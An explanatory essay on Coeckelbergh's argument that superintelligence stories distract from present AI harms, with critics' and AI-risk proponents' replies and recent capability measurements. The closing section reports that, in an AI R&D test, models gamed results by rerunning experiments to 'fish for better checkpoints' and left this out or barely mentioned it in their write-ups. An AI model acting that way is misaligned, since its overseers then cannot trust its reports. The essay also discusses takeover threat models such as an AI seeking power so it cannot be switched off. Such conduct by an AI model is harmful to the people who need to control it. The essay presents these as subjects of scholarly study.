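# Mark Coeckelbergh on superintelligence narratives as a distraction: the argument and the replies

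## What Coeckelbergh claims about superintelligence

Mark Coeckelbergh is a Belgian philosopher of technology who has taught at the University of Vienna since 2015 and joined the United Nations' scientific panel on AI in February 2026. In *AI Ethics* (2020), an introduction for general readers, he argued that stories about machines outgrowing humanity repeat much older religious and literary patterns and distract from harms AI systems already cause.

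*Superintelligence* is machine intelligence that far exceeds human intelligence in nearly every domain. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across a wide range of tasks. The *technological singularity* is a supposed moment when machine intelligence grows too fast for humans to follow. *Transhumanism* is the view that humans should use technology to overcome their biological limits, including ageing and death. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *AI-risk proponents* think existential risk from AI is real enough to deserve serious work now.

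On Coeckelbergh's side of the debate, a *narrative* is a shared story pattern through which people understand a technology and its future. *Present harms* are harms from AI systems already in use, such as biased decisions, surveillance and energy consumption. The *distraction claim* is that attention to superintelligence reduces the attention or resources that go to present harms.

### The story as Coeckelbergh retells it

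Chapter 2 of the book, "Superintelligence, Monsters, and the AI Apocalypse", begins with the people who popularized the idea that machines will one day master humans. Coeckelbergh names Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and a director of engineering at Google, among them. He writes that some people see this future as a dream, many see it as a nightmare, and others see it as both.

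Most of the detail comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom compares humanity's future position with that of gorillas today, whose fate depends entirely on us. Coeckelbergh reports two possible routes to superintelligence. In recursive self-improvement, an AI designs a better version of itself, which designs a better one still, and so on. In whole brain emulation, researchers scan a biological brain, model it and reproduce it in software, which they could connect to a robot body. Either route might set off what Bostrom and others call an intelligence explosion.

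The danger does not depend on malice or even consciousness. In Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth and its people into material for paperclips. Builders of such a system would therefore face the control problem of making sure it does what people want and respects their rights, perhaps by limiting its abilities or containing it. Coeckelbergh adds that a machine without a biological body would not even understand human suffering. Bostrom's argument does not need that premise, since a machine could fully understand suffering and still have no goal that gives it any weight.

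Kurzweil's version is more optimistic. Coeckelbergh traces the idea of the singularity from John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing, in the 1950s, through the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965, to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge in the 1990s. Kurzweil took up the word in 2005. He expects computing, genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together to produce a machine intelligence stronger than all human intelligence combined by around 2045. Humans will then, he thinks, merge with it and escape their biological limits.

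The historian Yuval Noah Harari imagines a future in which people still exist but gradually come to worship data and trust algorithms to decide for them. Once liberal institutions have collapsed, their only remaining hope is to dissolve into the flow of data. Musk has repeatedly called AI an existential threat, and thinks humans will probably die out unless they merge with machine intelligence or escape to Mars.

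In the chapter, Coeckelbergh presents transhumanism as a response to the prospect of superintelligence. Transhumanists reason that if machines are going to surpass people, then people need to be enhanced to become more intelligent, have less disease, live longer and possibly never die. Otherwise, they risk becoming the slow and inefficient part of a world that AI runs. Some transhumanists go further and ask why anyone should keep the biological parts.

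### From the far future to systems in use

After telling the story, Coeckelbergh briefly raises doubts about it. Superintelligence presupposes AGI, which some experts think impossible and others think unlikely, and he cites a 2016 White House report that put AGI at least decades away. Apart from the question of what will actually happen, he raises the worry that debate about the distant future distracts from the real risks of systems that companies and governments have already deployed. He credits this point to the AI researcher Kate Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo, who made it in 2016.

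In *AI Ethics for Real Scenarios Leave Sci Fi for the Movies*, a Social Trends Institute interview about the book, Coeckelbergh said more bluntly that far-future scenarios often dominate the ethical discussion and "distract from present and urgent ethical issues". His examples were surveillance, threats to privacy, bias, and the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for what an automated system does. He called science fiction a great starting point for philosophers, but wanted distance from "transhumanist fantasies about superintelligences".

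Later in the chapter, Coeckelbergh warns of a real risk that in the near future AI systems will not be intelligent enough, and that people will use them widely without sufficiently understanding their ethical and social effects. This claim gets less notice than the distraction claim but may be more useful. Unlike the danger Bostrom describes, which grows with the machine's ability, this risk grows with the gap between what a machine can do and the tasks people give it. In the interview, Coeckelbergh mentions a person who goes to prison or fails to get a loan on a machine's recommendation, and asks how anyone could explain the decision to that person. More capable systems would ease the worry about intelligence, but they would not obviously improve people's understanding and could make it worse.

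Coeckelbergh returns to this picture at the end of chapter 11, on policy. He sets aside the apocalyptic scenarios and describes how AI could go badly wrong without superintelligence, through a slow, steady build-up of technological risk that leaves people, societies, economies and the environment more vulnerable. He observes that nobody needs the equivalent of a driving licence to use AI, and that engineers, managers and officials need not take any course in its ethics. So people who do not know the risks of what they are using hold a good deal of power over others.

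In Chapter 2, Coeckelbergh also takes up an objection from the ethicist Paula Boddington, who questions whether intelligence should count as humanity's main feature and only final goal. He spends much of the chapter on cultural history and on who tells today's stories and who benefits from them. He treats the Golem, Frankenstein's monster and Plato's contempt for the body as forerunners of these stories.

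Coeckelbergh does not think that Western readers have to stay inside these stories. He suggests first that they look at other cultures, for instance Japan, where popular culture has often shown machines as helpers. Then he lists five ways of taking the discussion beyond hype, and the rest of the book follows them:

1. Use philosophy and science to examine the assumptions behind the scenarios. Is general intelligence possible in a machine? How do humans and machines differ? What moral status could an AI have?
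2. Look in more detail at what existing AI is and what it does in its various applications.
3. Discuss the more concrete and pressing ethical and social problems of AI as people use it today.
4. Think about AI policy for the near future.
5. Ask whether the public focus on AI helps at all, given the other problems humanity faces, and whether AI should be the only focus.

Superintelligence stays on the agenda but no longer has priority. The first item is to examine whether AGI is possible, which chapter 3 does. The fifth item is less comfortable for Coeckelbergh, since it applies to books on AI ethics as much as to books on superintelligence.

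### Climate change, benevolent machines and leaving the Earth

Chapter 12 takes up the fifth item. Coeckelbergh goes through the United Nations' list of global problems, including war, poverty, scarce drinking water and environmental damage. He finds it ethically suspicious that some people imagine a future superintelligence while others struggle to get water. He then asks why we should worry about AI when climate change endangers the future of the planet.

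Coeckelbergh's comparison of climate change with superintelligence rests on evidence and timing. Temperatures and sea levels are already rising, so climate change is a present problem. He writes that concerns about the climate also have much better scientific support than transhumanists' concerns about superintelligence. That was hard to dispute given the evidence in 2020. But an AI-risk proponent would also want to compare how much humanity stands to lose from each danger, and Coeckelbergh does not do that here. He remarks in passing that climate change appeals to educated people in the West because they had grown tired of postmodern scepticism and were glad of a solid, universal problem. He does not treat this appeal as a reason to doubt climate change, so presumably the appeal of the superintelligence story is no reason to doubt that story either.

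Coeckelbergh acknowledges that AI might help with the climate by finding patterns in environmental data or managing energy grids. He objects to imagining this help as coming from a superintelligent AI that knows better than people what is good for them, and that serves humanity by getting people to act in their own interest and the planet's. Such an AI would distribute resources according to its analysis of the data, and would run both the planet's life-support system and the humans. He calls this the technical equivalent of Plato's philosopher-king, the wise ruler who governs because he knows best.

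Coeckelbergh has two objections to giving a superintelligent machine control of the planet. It would be authoritarian and override human autonomy, and it would deepen the problem it was meant to solve. He frames that problem with the idea of the Anthropocene, a proposed geological epoch in which humans alter the whole Earth. On his reading, the trouble is that humans exert too much control and habitually treat the planet as a resource. Handing that control to a machine would extend the habit until the whole planet became a machine for human use. Eventually the machines might treat humans as children in need of care, and later perhaps ignore them altogether.

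Coeckelbergh grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligence could exist and mean well, but he still thinks the result would be bad. He is arguing here against people who hope for superintelligence, and many who fear it would agree with him.

Coeckelbergh last criticizes the wish to escape Earth. Musk's company launched one of his sports cars into space in 2018, and Musk plans a colony on Mars. Coeckelbergh told the Social Trends Institute that the billionaires' projects "do little to solve the problems we have on earth". He doesn't object to space travel itself. He said in the same interview that he too dreams of going, and the book lists benefits such as the testing of sustainable technology.

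Coeckelbergh also draws on Hannah Arendt, the German-born political philosopher who wrote *The Human Condition* (1958) just after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Arendt saw in modern science a deep desire to leave the Earth. Rockets serve that desire literally, and mathematics serves it by abstracting from the messy, bodily and political life that people lead on the ground. Coeckelbergh reads the transhumanists' dreams of superintelligence, in which both the body and the planet are prisons, as later products of the same alienation. AI then risks becoming an "alienation machine, an instrument to leave the Earth", a phrase from the book that Santoni de Sio (2021) quotes in *Mark Coeckelbergh, AI Ethics, Mit Press, 2021*. Coeckelbergh blames the combination of certain technologies with certain narratives, and he adds that the rich would be best placed in any departure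 from Earth.

This diagnosis has some force when applied to Kurzweil or the Mars plans, but it fits people who fear superintelligence much less well. Someone who wants to prevent an AI from destroying life on Earth has no obvious wish to leave the planet. Coeckelbergh tends to treat the hopeful and fearful versions as one family of stories. That is fair as cultural history, since Bostrom belongs to both camps, but it makes it unclear which view he is criticizing when the question is whether the fear has good grounds.

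### The argument in four claims

Taken apart, the argument contains four claims, and each needs a different sort of evidence.

1. Cultural origin: ideas about superintelligence, the singularity and transhumanism resemble, and in part descend from, older religious, philosophical and literary patterns. Historians of ideas can check this.
2. Interests served: some people gain from the spread of these stories. In chapter 2 this is a question that Coeckelbergh recommends asking. Only in chapter 12, on the wealthy and their rockets, does he come near to answering it.
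3. Remoteness: superintelligence, if it is possible at all, lies far in the future. This is a forecast, and it ages.
4. Distraction: attention to superintelligence comes at the expense of present harms. In chapter 2 Coeckelbergh cites Crawford and Calo for this and offers no measurement of anyone's attention or spending.

The fourth claim depends on the third. If superintelligence were ten years away, preparing for it would hardly count as a distraction, even if people neglected other problems meanwhile. The first claim is largely independent of the others. Coeckelbergh does not infer from it that the danger is unreal, which would be a genetic fallacy, the error of judging a claim true or false by its origin. He writes that the links with older stories exist whether we accept or reject the ideas themselves. He also grants that transhumanists usually have nothing to do with doomsday sects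 and keep their distance from religion.

He also does not say that superintelligence is impossible. Chapter 3 opens with the conditional claim that if machines cannot have general intelligence, nobody needs to worry about superintelligence. Santoni de Sio says he argued that such concerns are "ethically irrelevant for now", which is stronger than anything in chapter 2. An earlier piece in *Wired* had a title more favourable to the other side, "Sure, Artificial Intelligence May End Our World, But That Is Not the Main Problem". Coeckelbergh (2014) announced the piece on his website in *Article about artificial intelligence in WIRED*.

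### Coeckelbergh's later work

Two years after *AI Ethics*, Coeckelbergh (2022) turned to freedom, justice, democracy and power in *The Political Philosophy of AI*, which discusses superintelligence only briefly, in chapters 2 and 6. In chapter 2's discussion of coercion (pages 11 to 16, according to Schmidt's *Book review*), he considers robots that physically restrain elderly people for their own safety. He finds that prospect more realistic than a superintelligent AI seizing power, which he regards as distant and as science fiction, though he allows that such a takeover might also deprive people of their liberty. Chapter 6 covers challenges to human-centred politics, including the transhumanist prediction that superintelligent agents will supersede humans. In the introduction (chapter 1), Coeckelbergh says he wants to ask whether a takeover by a superintelligence would mean the end of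 human freedom, justice and democracy.

The claim that superintelligence is remote still appears in the 2022 book, but only in a single sentence, and the book treats superintelligence as a question for political theory. Its main argument is about political power. In *Power, Knowledge, and AI in Political Decision-Making*, the philosopher Babushkina (2023) reconstructs that argument as a warning that AI could bring democracies to the edge of totalitarianism as individuals, corporations or AI itself accumulate power.

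Coeckelbergh has not retracted any of the four claims since 2023, but his emphasis has shifted towards power and religion. In *Europa moet niet proberen om Silicon Valley te kopiëren* (Hulstaert, 2026), an interview with the Belgian magazine *Knack* that does not mention superintelligence, he says that a few billionaires largely determine what the future looks like. He objects to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, shaping society without democratic control, and he speaks of "technofascism", a word he says he chose for its rhetorical effect.

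One answer in that interview fits awkwardly with Coeckelbergh's 2020 book, *AI Ethics*. Hulstaert asked why so few people seem worried. Coeckelbergh replied that the greatest risks stay abstract at first, as climate change did for a long time, when it was a matter of models and predictions. He meant the risks to democracy, which he thinks are approaching faster than people realise. He had used climate change in the book to argue that the case for worrying about superintelligence was thin, but here he used it to show that people overlook serious dangers that still exist mainly in forecasts. AI-risk proponents could say the same about the dangers they describe.

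Coeckelbergh (2026) expands the claim about cultural origins into a book, *Artificial Religion*, which looks for the religious patterns of thought and existential longings behind Western ideas about machines and connects them with the power of technology companies. In an endorsement, Robert Geraci, who wrote the earlier study *Apocalyptic AI*, says the book's subject runs "From Greek myths to Silicon Valley superintelligence".

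Critics often call superintelligence a myth. In chapter 2 of *AI Ethics*, Coeckelbergh kept that word for the ancient tales, such as those of Pygmalion and Prometheus, and called the modern stories narratives. By 2026, "myth" was in the subtitle of his new book, *On AI, Myth, and Power*, and the description on his website used the phrase "the myth of AI".

AI-risk proponents have replied to the distraction argument that many critics make, but not to Coeckelbergh by name. The paper *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, for example, reconstructs a "Distraction Argument" from public statements by the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg.

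## Do old stories and interested tellers discredit the idea?

Stories about artificial creatures are much older than computers. Sumerian, Chinese, Jewish, Christian and Islamic traditions all include stories of living beings that came from lifeless matter, and in the *Iliad* the god Hephaestus keeps golden servants who look like women. Coeckelbergh collects such stories in chapter 2 of *AI Ethics* because he thinks they still shape how people picture superintelligence. Even if he is right, whether that makes the danger less likely to be real is a separate question.

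### The older sources

In the legend of the Golem, a sixteenth-century rabbi makes a monster out of clay and then loses control of it, which Coeckelbergh reads as an early version of the control problem. He sees a warning against the same overreach in the Greek myth of Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods and suffered for it every day afterwards. Mary Shelley subtitled *Frankenstein* (1818) "The Modern Prometheus" and made the creation of life a scientific project that used electricity, then very new. Victor Frankenstein never masters his creature, as the rabbi eventually does. Because the creature runs away after its maker rejects it, Coeckelbergh draws the lesson for AI ethics that scientists should accept responsibility for their inventions. He does not think Shelley was attacking science.

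In both stories the creature also becomes its maker's rival. Coeckelbergh follows that pattern through the play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which robot slaves revolt, to films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Ex Machina*. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov called the fear behind such stories the "Frankenstein complex".

Transhumanism has different ancestors. Plato thought of the body as the soul's prison and ranked eternal forms above the changing things of this world. The Gnostics, a religious movement of the second-century Mediterranean, held that all matter was evil and hoped to free a divine spark from the human body. Coeckelbergh sees both ideas in the hope of uploading a mind into a machine. He also calls the AI algorithm a Platonic machine, since it extracts a form (the model) from the world of appearances (the data). That comparison is looser than the others, because it applies equally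 to other models built from data, such as those used in weather forecasting.

The wish to live for ever is older still. In one of the earliest written stories, Gilgamesh, king of Uruk, goes looking for immortality after his friend Enkidu dies. He finds a plant that restores youth, but a snake steals it, and he has to accept that he will die. Coeckelbergh places transhumanists in this tradition, along with the people who sought an elixir of life and the scientists who now study ageing.

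His last source is apocalyptic religion. The Greek word *apocalypse* meant an unveiling, and in Jewish and Christian thought it came to mean a vision of how history ends, often with violent destruction followed by a higher level of existence. Coeckelbergh says the singularity resembles this to some extent.

### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, had already made the comparison with apocalyptic religion in more detail, in two essays and then in the book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, summarize the result. Geraci compared the popular science books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with Jewish and Christian texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation, and found the same four elements in both:

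1. A universe split in two. In the AI version the split runs between mind and body, or software and hardware.
2. Alienation from the present state of things, because biological minds learn slowly and bodies die.
3. A glorious new world that will put an end to this. Moravec calls it the "Mind Fire", an intelligence that spreads across the universe.
4. Transformed human beings, who upload their minds into machines so that they can live there.

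The order of events matches too. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the final destruction and the New Jerusalem. In the AI version, technology first produces a paradise on Earth and then eliminates biological life.

This is better evidence than Coeckelbergh's quick survey, since anyone can check the elements one by one against the texts. It still doesn't quite prove descent, because people who are afraid of dying might arrive at similar hopes without borrowing them. Gilgamesh hoped to escape death long before Revelation was written. The influence of science fiction is easier to document. Geraci and Robinson note that I. J. Good, in his early paper on ultraintelligent machines, advised readers to take science fiction seriously.

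But Moravec and Kurzweil are optimists. Geraci's third and fourth elements describe a salvation, which people who expect a badly designed AI to kill everybody don't offer. So Geraci supports Coeckelbergh on transhumanism and the singularity, but much less on the fear of losing control. The Golem story is a closer precedent for that fear.

Scholars also disagree about whether any of this amounts to religion. In *AI and Religion*, the Heidelberg scholar Prohl (2026) writes that AI "has long since become a religion" because of how people talk about it and deal with it. The ethicist Peter Kirchschlaeger objects in the University of Lucerne's *Belief in the Sacred Super AI* (2026) that nobody can have a personal relationship with the divine through AI. They disagree about what a religion is, and the danger would be the same whichever of them is right.

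### The contrast with Japan

Coeckelbergh connects Japan's friendlier view of machines with Shinto, a nature religion in which a machine could in principle have a spirit and even be sacred. He finds no Frankenstein complex there, no rivalry between people and machines, and no Platonic wish to escape from matter. Time in nature religions is also cyclical, and as far as he knows, Eastern culture has no ideas about an end of time.

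That is too sweeping, since many medieval Japanese Buddhists believed they were living in *mappō*, the last and degenerate age of the Buddha's teaching. Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, makes a more general complaint in *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*, an interview with Brickell. She says people often contrast a rational West with "animism" elsewhere "in very shallow or broad strokes" and overlook the animism of the West. She was not talking about Coeckelbergh, who does mention that the West once had nature religions.

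Even a rough contrast is enough for his purpose of showing that people can respond to machines with something other than fear. It doesn't show which response is correct, since readers of *Frankenstein* may worry too much and people who grew up with friendly robots may worry too little.

### Separating the paperclips from the premises

AI-risk proponents can accept all of this history and reply that rejecting their case because of it would be the genetic fallacy. Research on ageing is no less sound because Gilgamesh wanted to live for ever. Early geologists mocked theories of sudden catastrophe as sensational, and the story of Noah's flood was an obvious precursor to such theories. Yet geologists now accept, because of the crater and the debris, that an asteroid struck the Earth 66 million years ago.

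Coeckelbergh himself argued earlier, in *How 'Secular' and 'Modern' are our Technological Practices and Culture?* (2015), that Judeo-Christian forms of thinking still pervade modern technology in general. If so, a religious background cannot be what makes superintelligence suspect, since ordinary technology has one too.

Someone retelling *AI Ethics* can easily commit the fallacy. Santoni de Sio praises the book for showing that worries about superintelligence are "not particularly original from a philosophical point of view". That might bother a philosopher, but a lack of originality doesn't make a warning wrong.

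Bostrom's paperclip machine is a good case to test, because it looks so much like a fable. A maker gives a servant one trivial task, the servant carries it out too well, and the world ends. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who places most of his own contributions on the AI safety side, sets out the argument without the fable. The basic case, according to Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, has three premises:

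1. It is possible to build a machine vastly superior to humans in the mental abilities that matter for taking over the world.
2. People could achieve this in the not-too-distant future.
3. Unless its builders make sure that its goals closely match human values, the machine may develop very different goals and put them before human welfare.

If all three premises are true, anyone who keeps building more capable AI without solving the problem in the third risks a conflict that humanity could lose.

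None of these premises involves paperclips. The fable assumes the first two and illustrates part of the third, that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still pursue a pointless goal. Any other goal would do. For readers who find paperclips too cartoonish, Häggström recommends Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's Production Web scenario, in which a network of automated companies gradually slips out of human control. Its plot is completely different, but it relies on the same premises. If the first premise is false, no version of the story gives anyone a reason to worry, however well someone tells it.

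The comparison with *Frankenstein* also weakens once the premises are stated. Shelley's creature resents the man who abandoned it, whereas the paperclip machine has no grievance and never rebels. But the machine's enormous power, though dramatic, is part of the first premise, so a reader who finds that power far-fetched has a real objection.

Häggström argues that AI ethicists who think existential risk from AI is negligible should explain which arguments are flawed, but complains that "they rarely provide such explanations". He quotes Meredith Whittaker, who called the risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", and Melanie Mitchell, who called it "just science fiction". Both remarks assign the risk to a genre without identifying a false premise. Häggström adds that someone in 1920 would also have taken a moon landing in 1969 for science fiction.

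His complaint is mostly fair, but some critics do answer it. In chapter 3, Coeckelbergh addresses the first premise by reviewing philosophers' doubts about general intelligence in machines, though he doesn't settle the matter. The artist and researcher Grba (2025) objects in *Insidious Imaginaries* that Bostrom simply assumes superintelligence is possible, and sees no reason why software with a fixed goal would make domination its ultimate purpose. The first objection is relevant, but the second misses Bostrom's argument that a machine would seek power only as a means. He reasons that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without someone switching the machine off.

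Häggström then does something rather similar to what he criticizes by offering psychological explanations, including political leanings, for why AI ethicists dismiss the risk. He does so only after arguing for the premises, and he calls this the most speculative part of his essay. But a critic could explain Häggström's views in the same way, and neither explanation would show who was right.

### What a story can do even if its premises are true

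Coeckelbergh looks at the history because he hopes that understanding why some narratives spread will help people write new ones. That purpose does not require the premise of the existing narratives to be false.

Even if all three of Häggström's premises are true, they leave open much of what to watch for, whom to consult and what to do. Simeone (2022), in *Unknown Future, Repeated Present*, argues that narrative choices determine "which harms we address, how soon we act, whose voices we listen to". She compares Bostrom with Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who thinks talk of an intelligence explosion is an irresponsible distraction. Bostrom's scenarios tend to be sudden and spectacular, such as one in which a cooperative machine strikes without warning. Floridi draws attention to slow and undramatic suffering, which the critic Rob Nixon calls "slow violence". A government that prepared only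 for a sudden takeover might miss a gradual loss of control, though the premises allow for both.

Stories also affect who counts as an expert. If the danger is a servant that misunderstands its orders, the obvious expert is an engineer who can write better ones. Coeckelbergh reads *Frankenstein* as a story about a maker who walked away from his responsibilities, which would be a matter for lawyers and legislators. The word "alignment", for making AI systems do what humans want, fits the first story. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects that it treats a political challenge as a technical one. Grba similarly argues that Russell writes as if human interests did not conflict. Someone has to decide whose values the machine gets, and knowing how to program does not qualify a person to make that decision.

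Häggström himself provides the best evidence that the remedies people discuss depend on more than the premises they accept. He reports that until about 2022, AI safety researchers treated talk of slowing down AI development as more or less taboo because they were afraid of looking like Luddites. They avoided this obvious remedy even though they accepted the danger.

Simeone infers the power of narratives from close reading and does not measure their effect on readers or governments, so "determine" is probably too strong. Her material also counts against sceptics, because someone who expects the future to be a calm continuation of the present is following a story pattern too. She draws on the novelist Amitav Ghosh, who argues that realist fiction keeps improbable events in the background and so leaves people badly prepared for climate change.

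### Who benefits from the warning

In his December 2025 essay, James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that superintelligence talk is a strategy for power. Company leaders warn that the technology could destroy humanity, then present themselves as the only people responsible enough to build it. That role requires huge investment, little regulation and decisions made by very few people. Investors may also stop asking when a company will make a profit if they think it is building humanity's last invention, and O'Sullivan thinks this explains why Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI. The usual forecast of AGI in five to 20 years also suits the companies, he says, because it is near enough to justify spending now and far enough away to put off accountability.

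Much of this is convincing about who gains from the story, but less convincing about motive. O'Sullivan calls the effect "neither accidental nor benign", but he shows only that companies profit from the story, which they could do while believing it. There is also a tension between his claim that the story helps companies avoid regulation and his complaint that it has led American, British and European authorities to direct rules and oversight at the most advanced models, which are the ones these companies build.

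In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman over his candour, staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman came back. O'Sullivan concludes that the crisis was about profit and never about saving humanity. Here too, an AI-risk proponent could accept his whole account and take it as a reason to worry more, since it suggests that a board cannot restrain a company that is building something dangerous.

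In 2026, critics added the movement's transhumanist roots to the charge. In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, the philosopher Crary (2026) traces these roots through Bostrom. As a graduate student, Bostrom joined an email list run by the Extropians, a transhumanist group, and in 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. In Crary's account, he then recast transhumanist ideas for academic philosophers, and longtermism, the view that protecting the very long-term future should be a moral priority, grew out of his work. Crary says this view gives AI companies moral cover to neglect the harm they do today. The American Social Science Research Council (SSRC, 2026) published an essay with a more careful version of the claim, that the religion of Silicon Valley only "sometimes" hides structures of power.

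Häggström has little patience with histories of this kind, and calls an earlier one, by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, "grievance archaeology". But according to Crary's history, when Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, he meant threats to humanity's potential to develop into the posthumanity that transhumanists imagine. On that definition, a humanity that lived forever in peace and good health but never became posthuman would have suffered an existential catastrophe. Here the idea's origin has shaped its content, and a reader can reject that content without committing a fallacy. Häggström's three premises would still stand. He no longer likes to use longtermist arguments in public, and prefers to say that AI may, within years, kill people who are alive today.

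Crary doesn't rely on history alone either. She rejects longtermism as a moral theory and doubts that language models will become agents that can step back and ask what they should believe or do. That doubt concerns the premises, and evidence can settle it.

### Warnings from outside, and the profit in denial

Altman's interest in the matter would be a good reason to discount the danger if his word were the only reason to believe in it. But many of the warnings come from people with no AI company to promote, such as the university researchers Russell and Yoshua Bengio. In March 2023, more than 33,000 people, including Bengio, signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, a step that would have cost the leading companies a great deal.

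These outsiders have some financial ties to the industry. The Future of Life Institute published the letter, and Crary reports that Musk gave the institute $14 million. Musk founded his own AI company in the same year as the letter, so he could have gained from a pause by his rivals. But most of the institute's funding came from Vitalik Buterin, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency and gave the institute $650 million in 2021.

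Companies can also profit from saying that there is no danger. Häggström describes a camp of AI accelerationists, among them the investor Marc Andreessen and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who think the greatest threat is that safety concerns and regulation will slow AI down, and who want companies to be free to race ahead. Crary says that accelerationists have gained ground on the "doomers" during Donald Trump's second term. They are a problem for O'Sullivan's theory, because if a company can serve its power either by warning of the danger or by denying it, we can't judge from its interests whether the danger exists.

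A speaker's interests are still a good reason to look for other sources and to read a proposed remedy carefully, especially if it leaves the speaker in charge. The history of an idea can explain why it became more popular than its evidence deserved. But neither can show that one of Häggström's premises is false. Critics most often go wrong by treating the Golem legend or a billionaire's interests as a complete refutation. AI-risk proponents tend to point out this fallacy correctly, but then write as though they had also defended their choice of remedy and of the people who should apply it.

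## Is superintelligence as remote as the argument assumes?

Häggström's second premise is a forecast that people could build a vastly superior machine in the not-too-distant future. In *AI Ethics*, Coeckelbergh leaned towards the opposite forecast but defended it only briefly. He cited the White House report that put AGI at least decades away and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who in 2016 accepted that AGI was possible in principle but thought it unlikely in practice.

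The distraction claim does not strictly depend on superintelligence being remote, and in the Arabic translation of the book the word "far" in "far future" is in brackets. But Coeckelbergh's order of priorities does, because superintelligence falls outside near-future policy only if it is a long way off.

### Dreyfus and Searle

If AGI is impossible, there is no need to argue about when it will arrive. In chapter 3, Coeckelbergh reviews doubts about whether it is possible, mainly those of two American philosophers, Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle.

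Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human skill rests on know-how, which people get from having a body and living in a world where things matter to them. An experienced driver doesn't consult a list of rules to see that a road looks dangerous. Dreyfus thought that nobody could write this know-how down as facts and instructions, so no program would have it or be able to tell what is relevant in a new situation.

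Searle's 1980 objection is the Chinese room. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room, receives questions in Chinese characters and follows a rule book to put together answers. The answers convince people outside that they are talking to a Chinese speaker, even though the person inside understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand either, since it only manipulates symbols.

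Searle's argument puts no limit on what a machine can do, because he assumes that the room's answers are perfect. A room that could break into a bank without understanding banks would be just as dangerous as one that understood them. His argument matters for whether a machine has a mind, and perhaps for how people should treat it, but hardly at all for Häggström's premises.

Dreyfus did claim that there are limits to what machines can do, so evidence can count against him. His main target was programs that follow explicit rules written by people. Coeckelbergh opens his book with a different kind of system, AlphaGo, which in March 2016 beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 at Go, a game that people thought only human intuition could master. AlphaGo had learned from millions of games instead of following its programmers' rules. Dreyfus's objection could survive as a weaker prediction that machines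 will stay bad at judging what is relevant or worth doing.

### What AI could do by late 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's "time horizon". Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and work out the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the horizon kept doubling at that pace, it would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, in just under two years.

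METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new evaluations for AI, METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures fit Dreyfus's critique of AI, but the coding results are harder to reconcile with it.

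The measure has held up fairly well to outside checks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the human times in several ways and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in each case. The horizons are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks barely get harder for an AI between two and 30 minutes of human time. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases, so some of the early growth was less impressive than it looks.

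Ordinary work is a harder test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data OpenAI and Google published on work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test at the research group Epoch AI in which six models attempted some of the group's own tasks. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

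AI research is the work that matters most to the remoteness premise, because recursive self-improvement depends on it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether a model could make a discovery in the field on its own. They chose a training method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and two models that had never seen the paper describing it. They asked each model to invent a method that would work as well, giving it 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and no internet access.

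Neither model came close. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much it slowed training. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still failed to match its result, which suggests that they have difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. But Owen and Bye tested only one discovery, and they add that recent models do far better than models from a year ago would have done.

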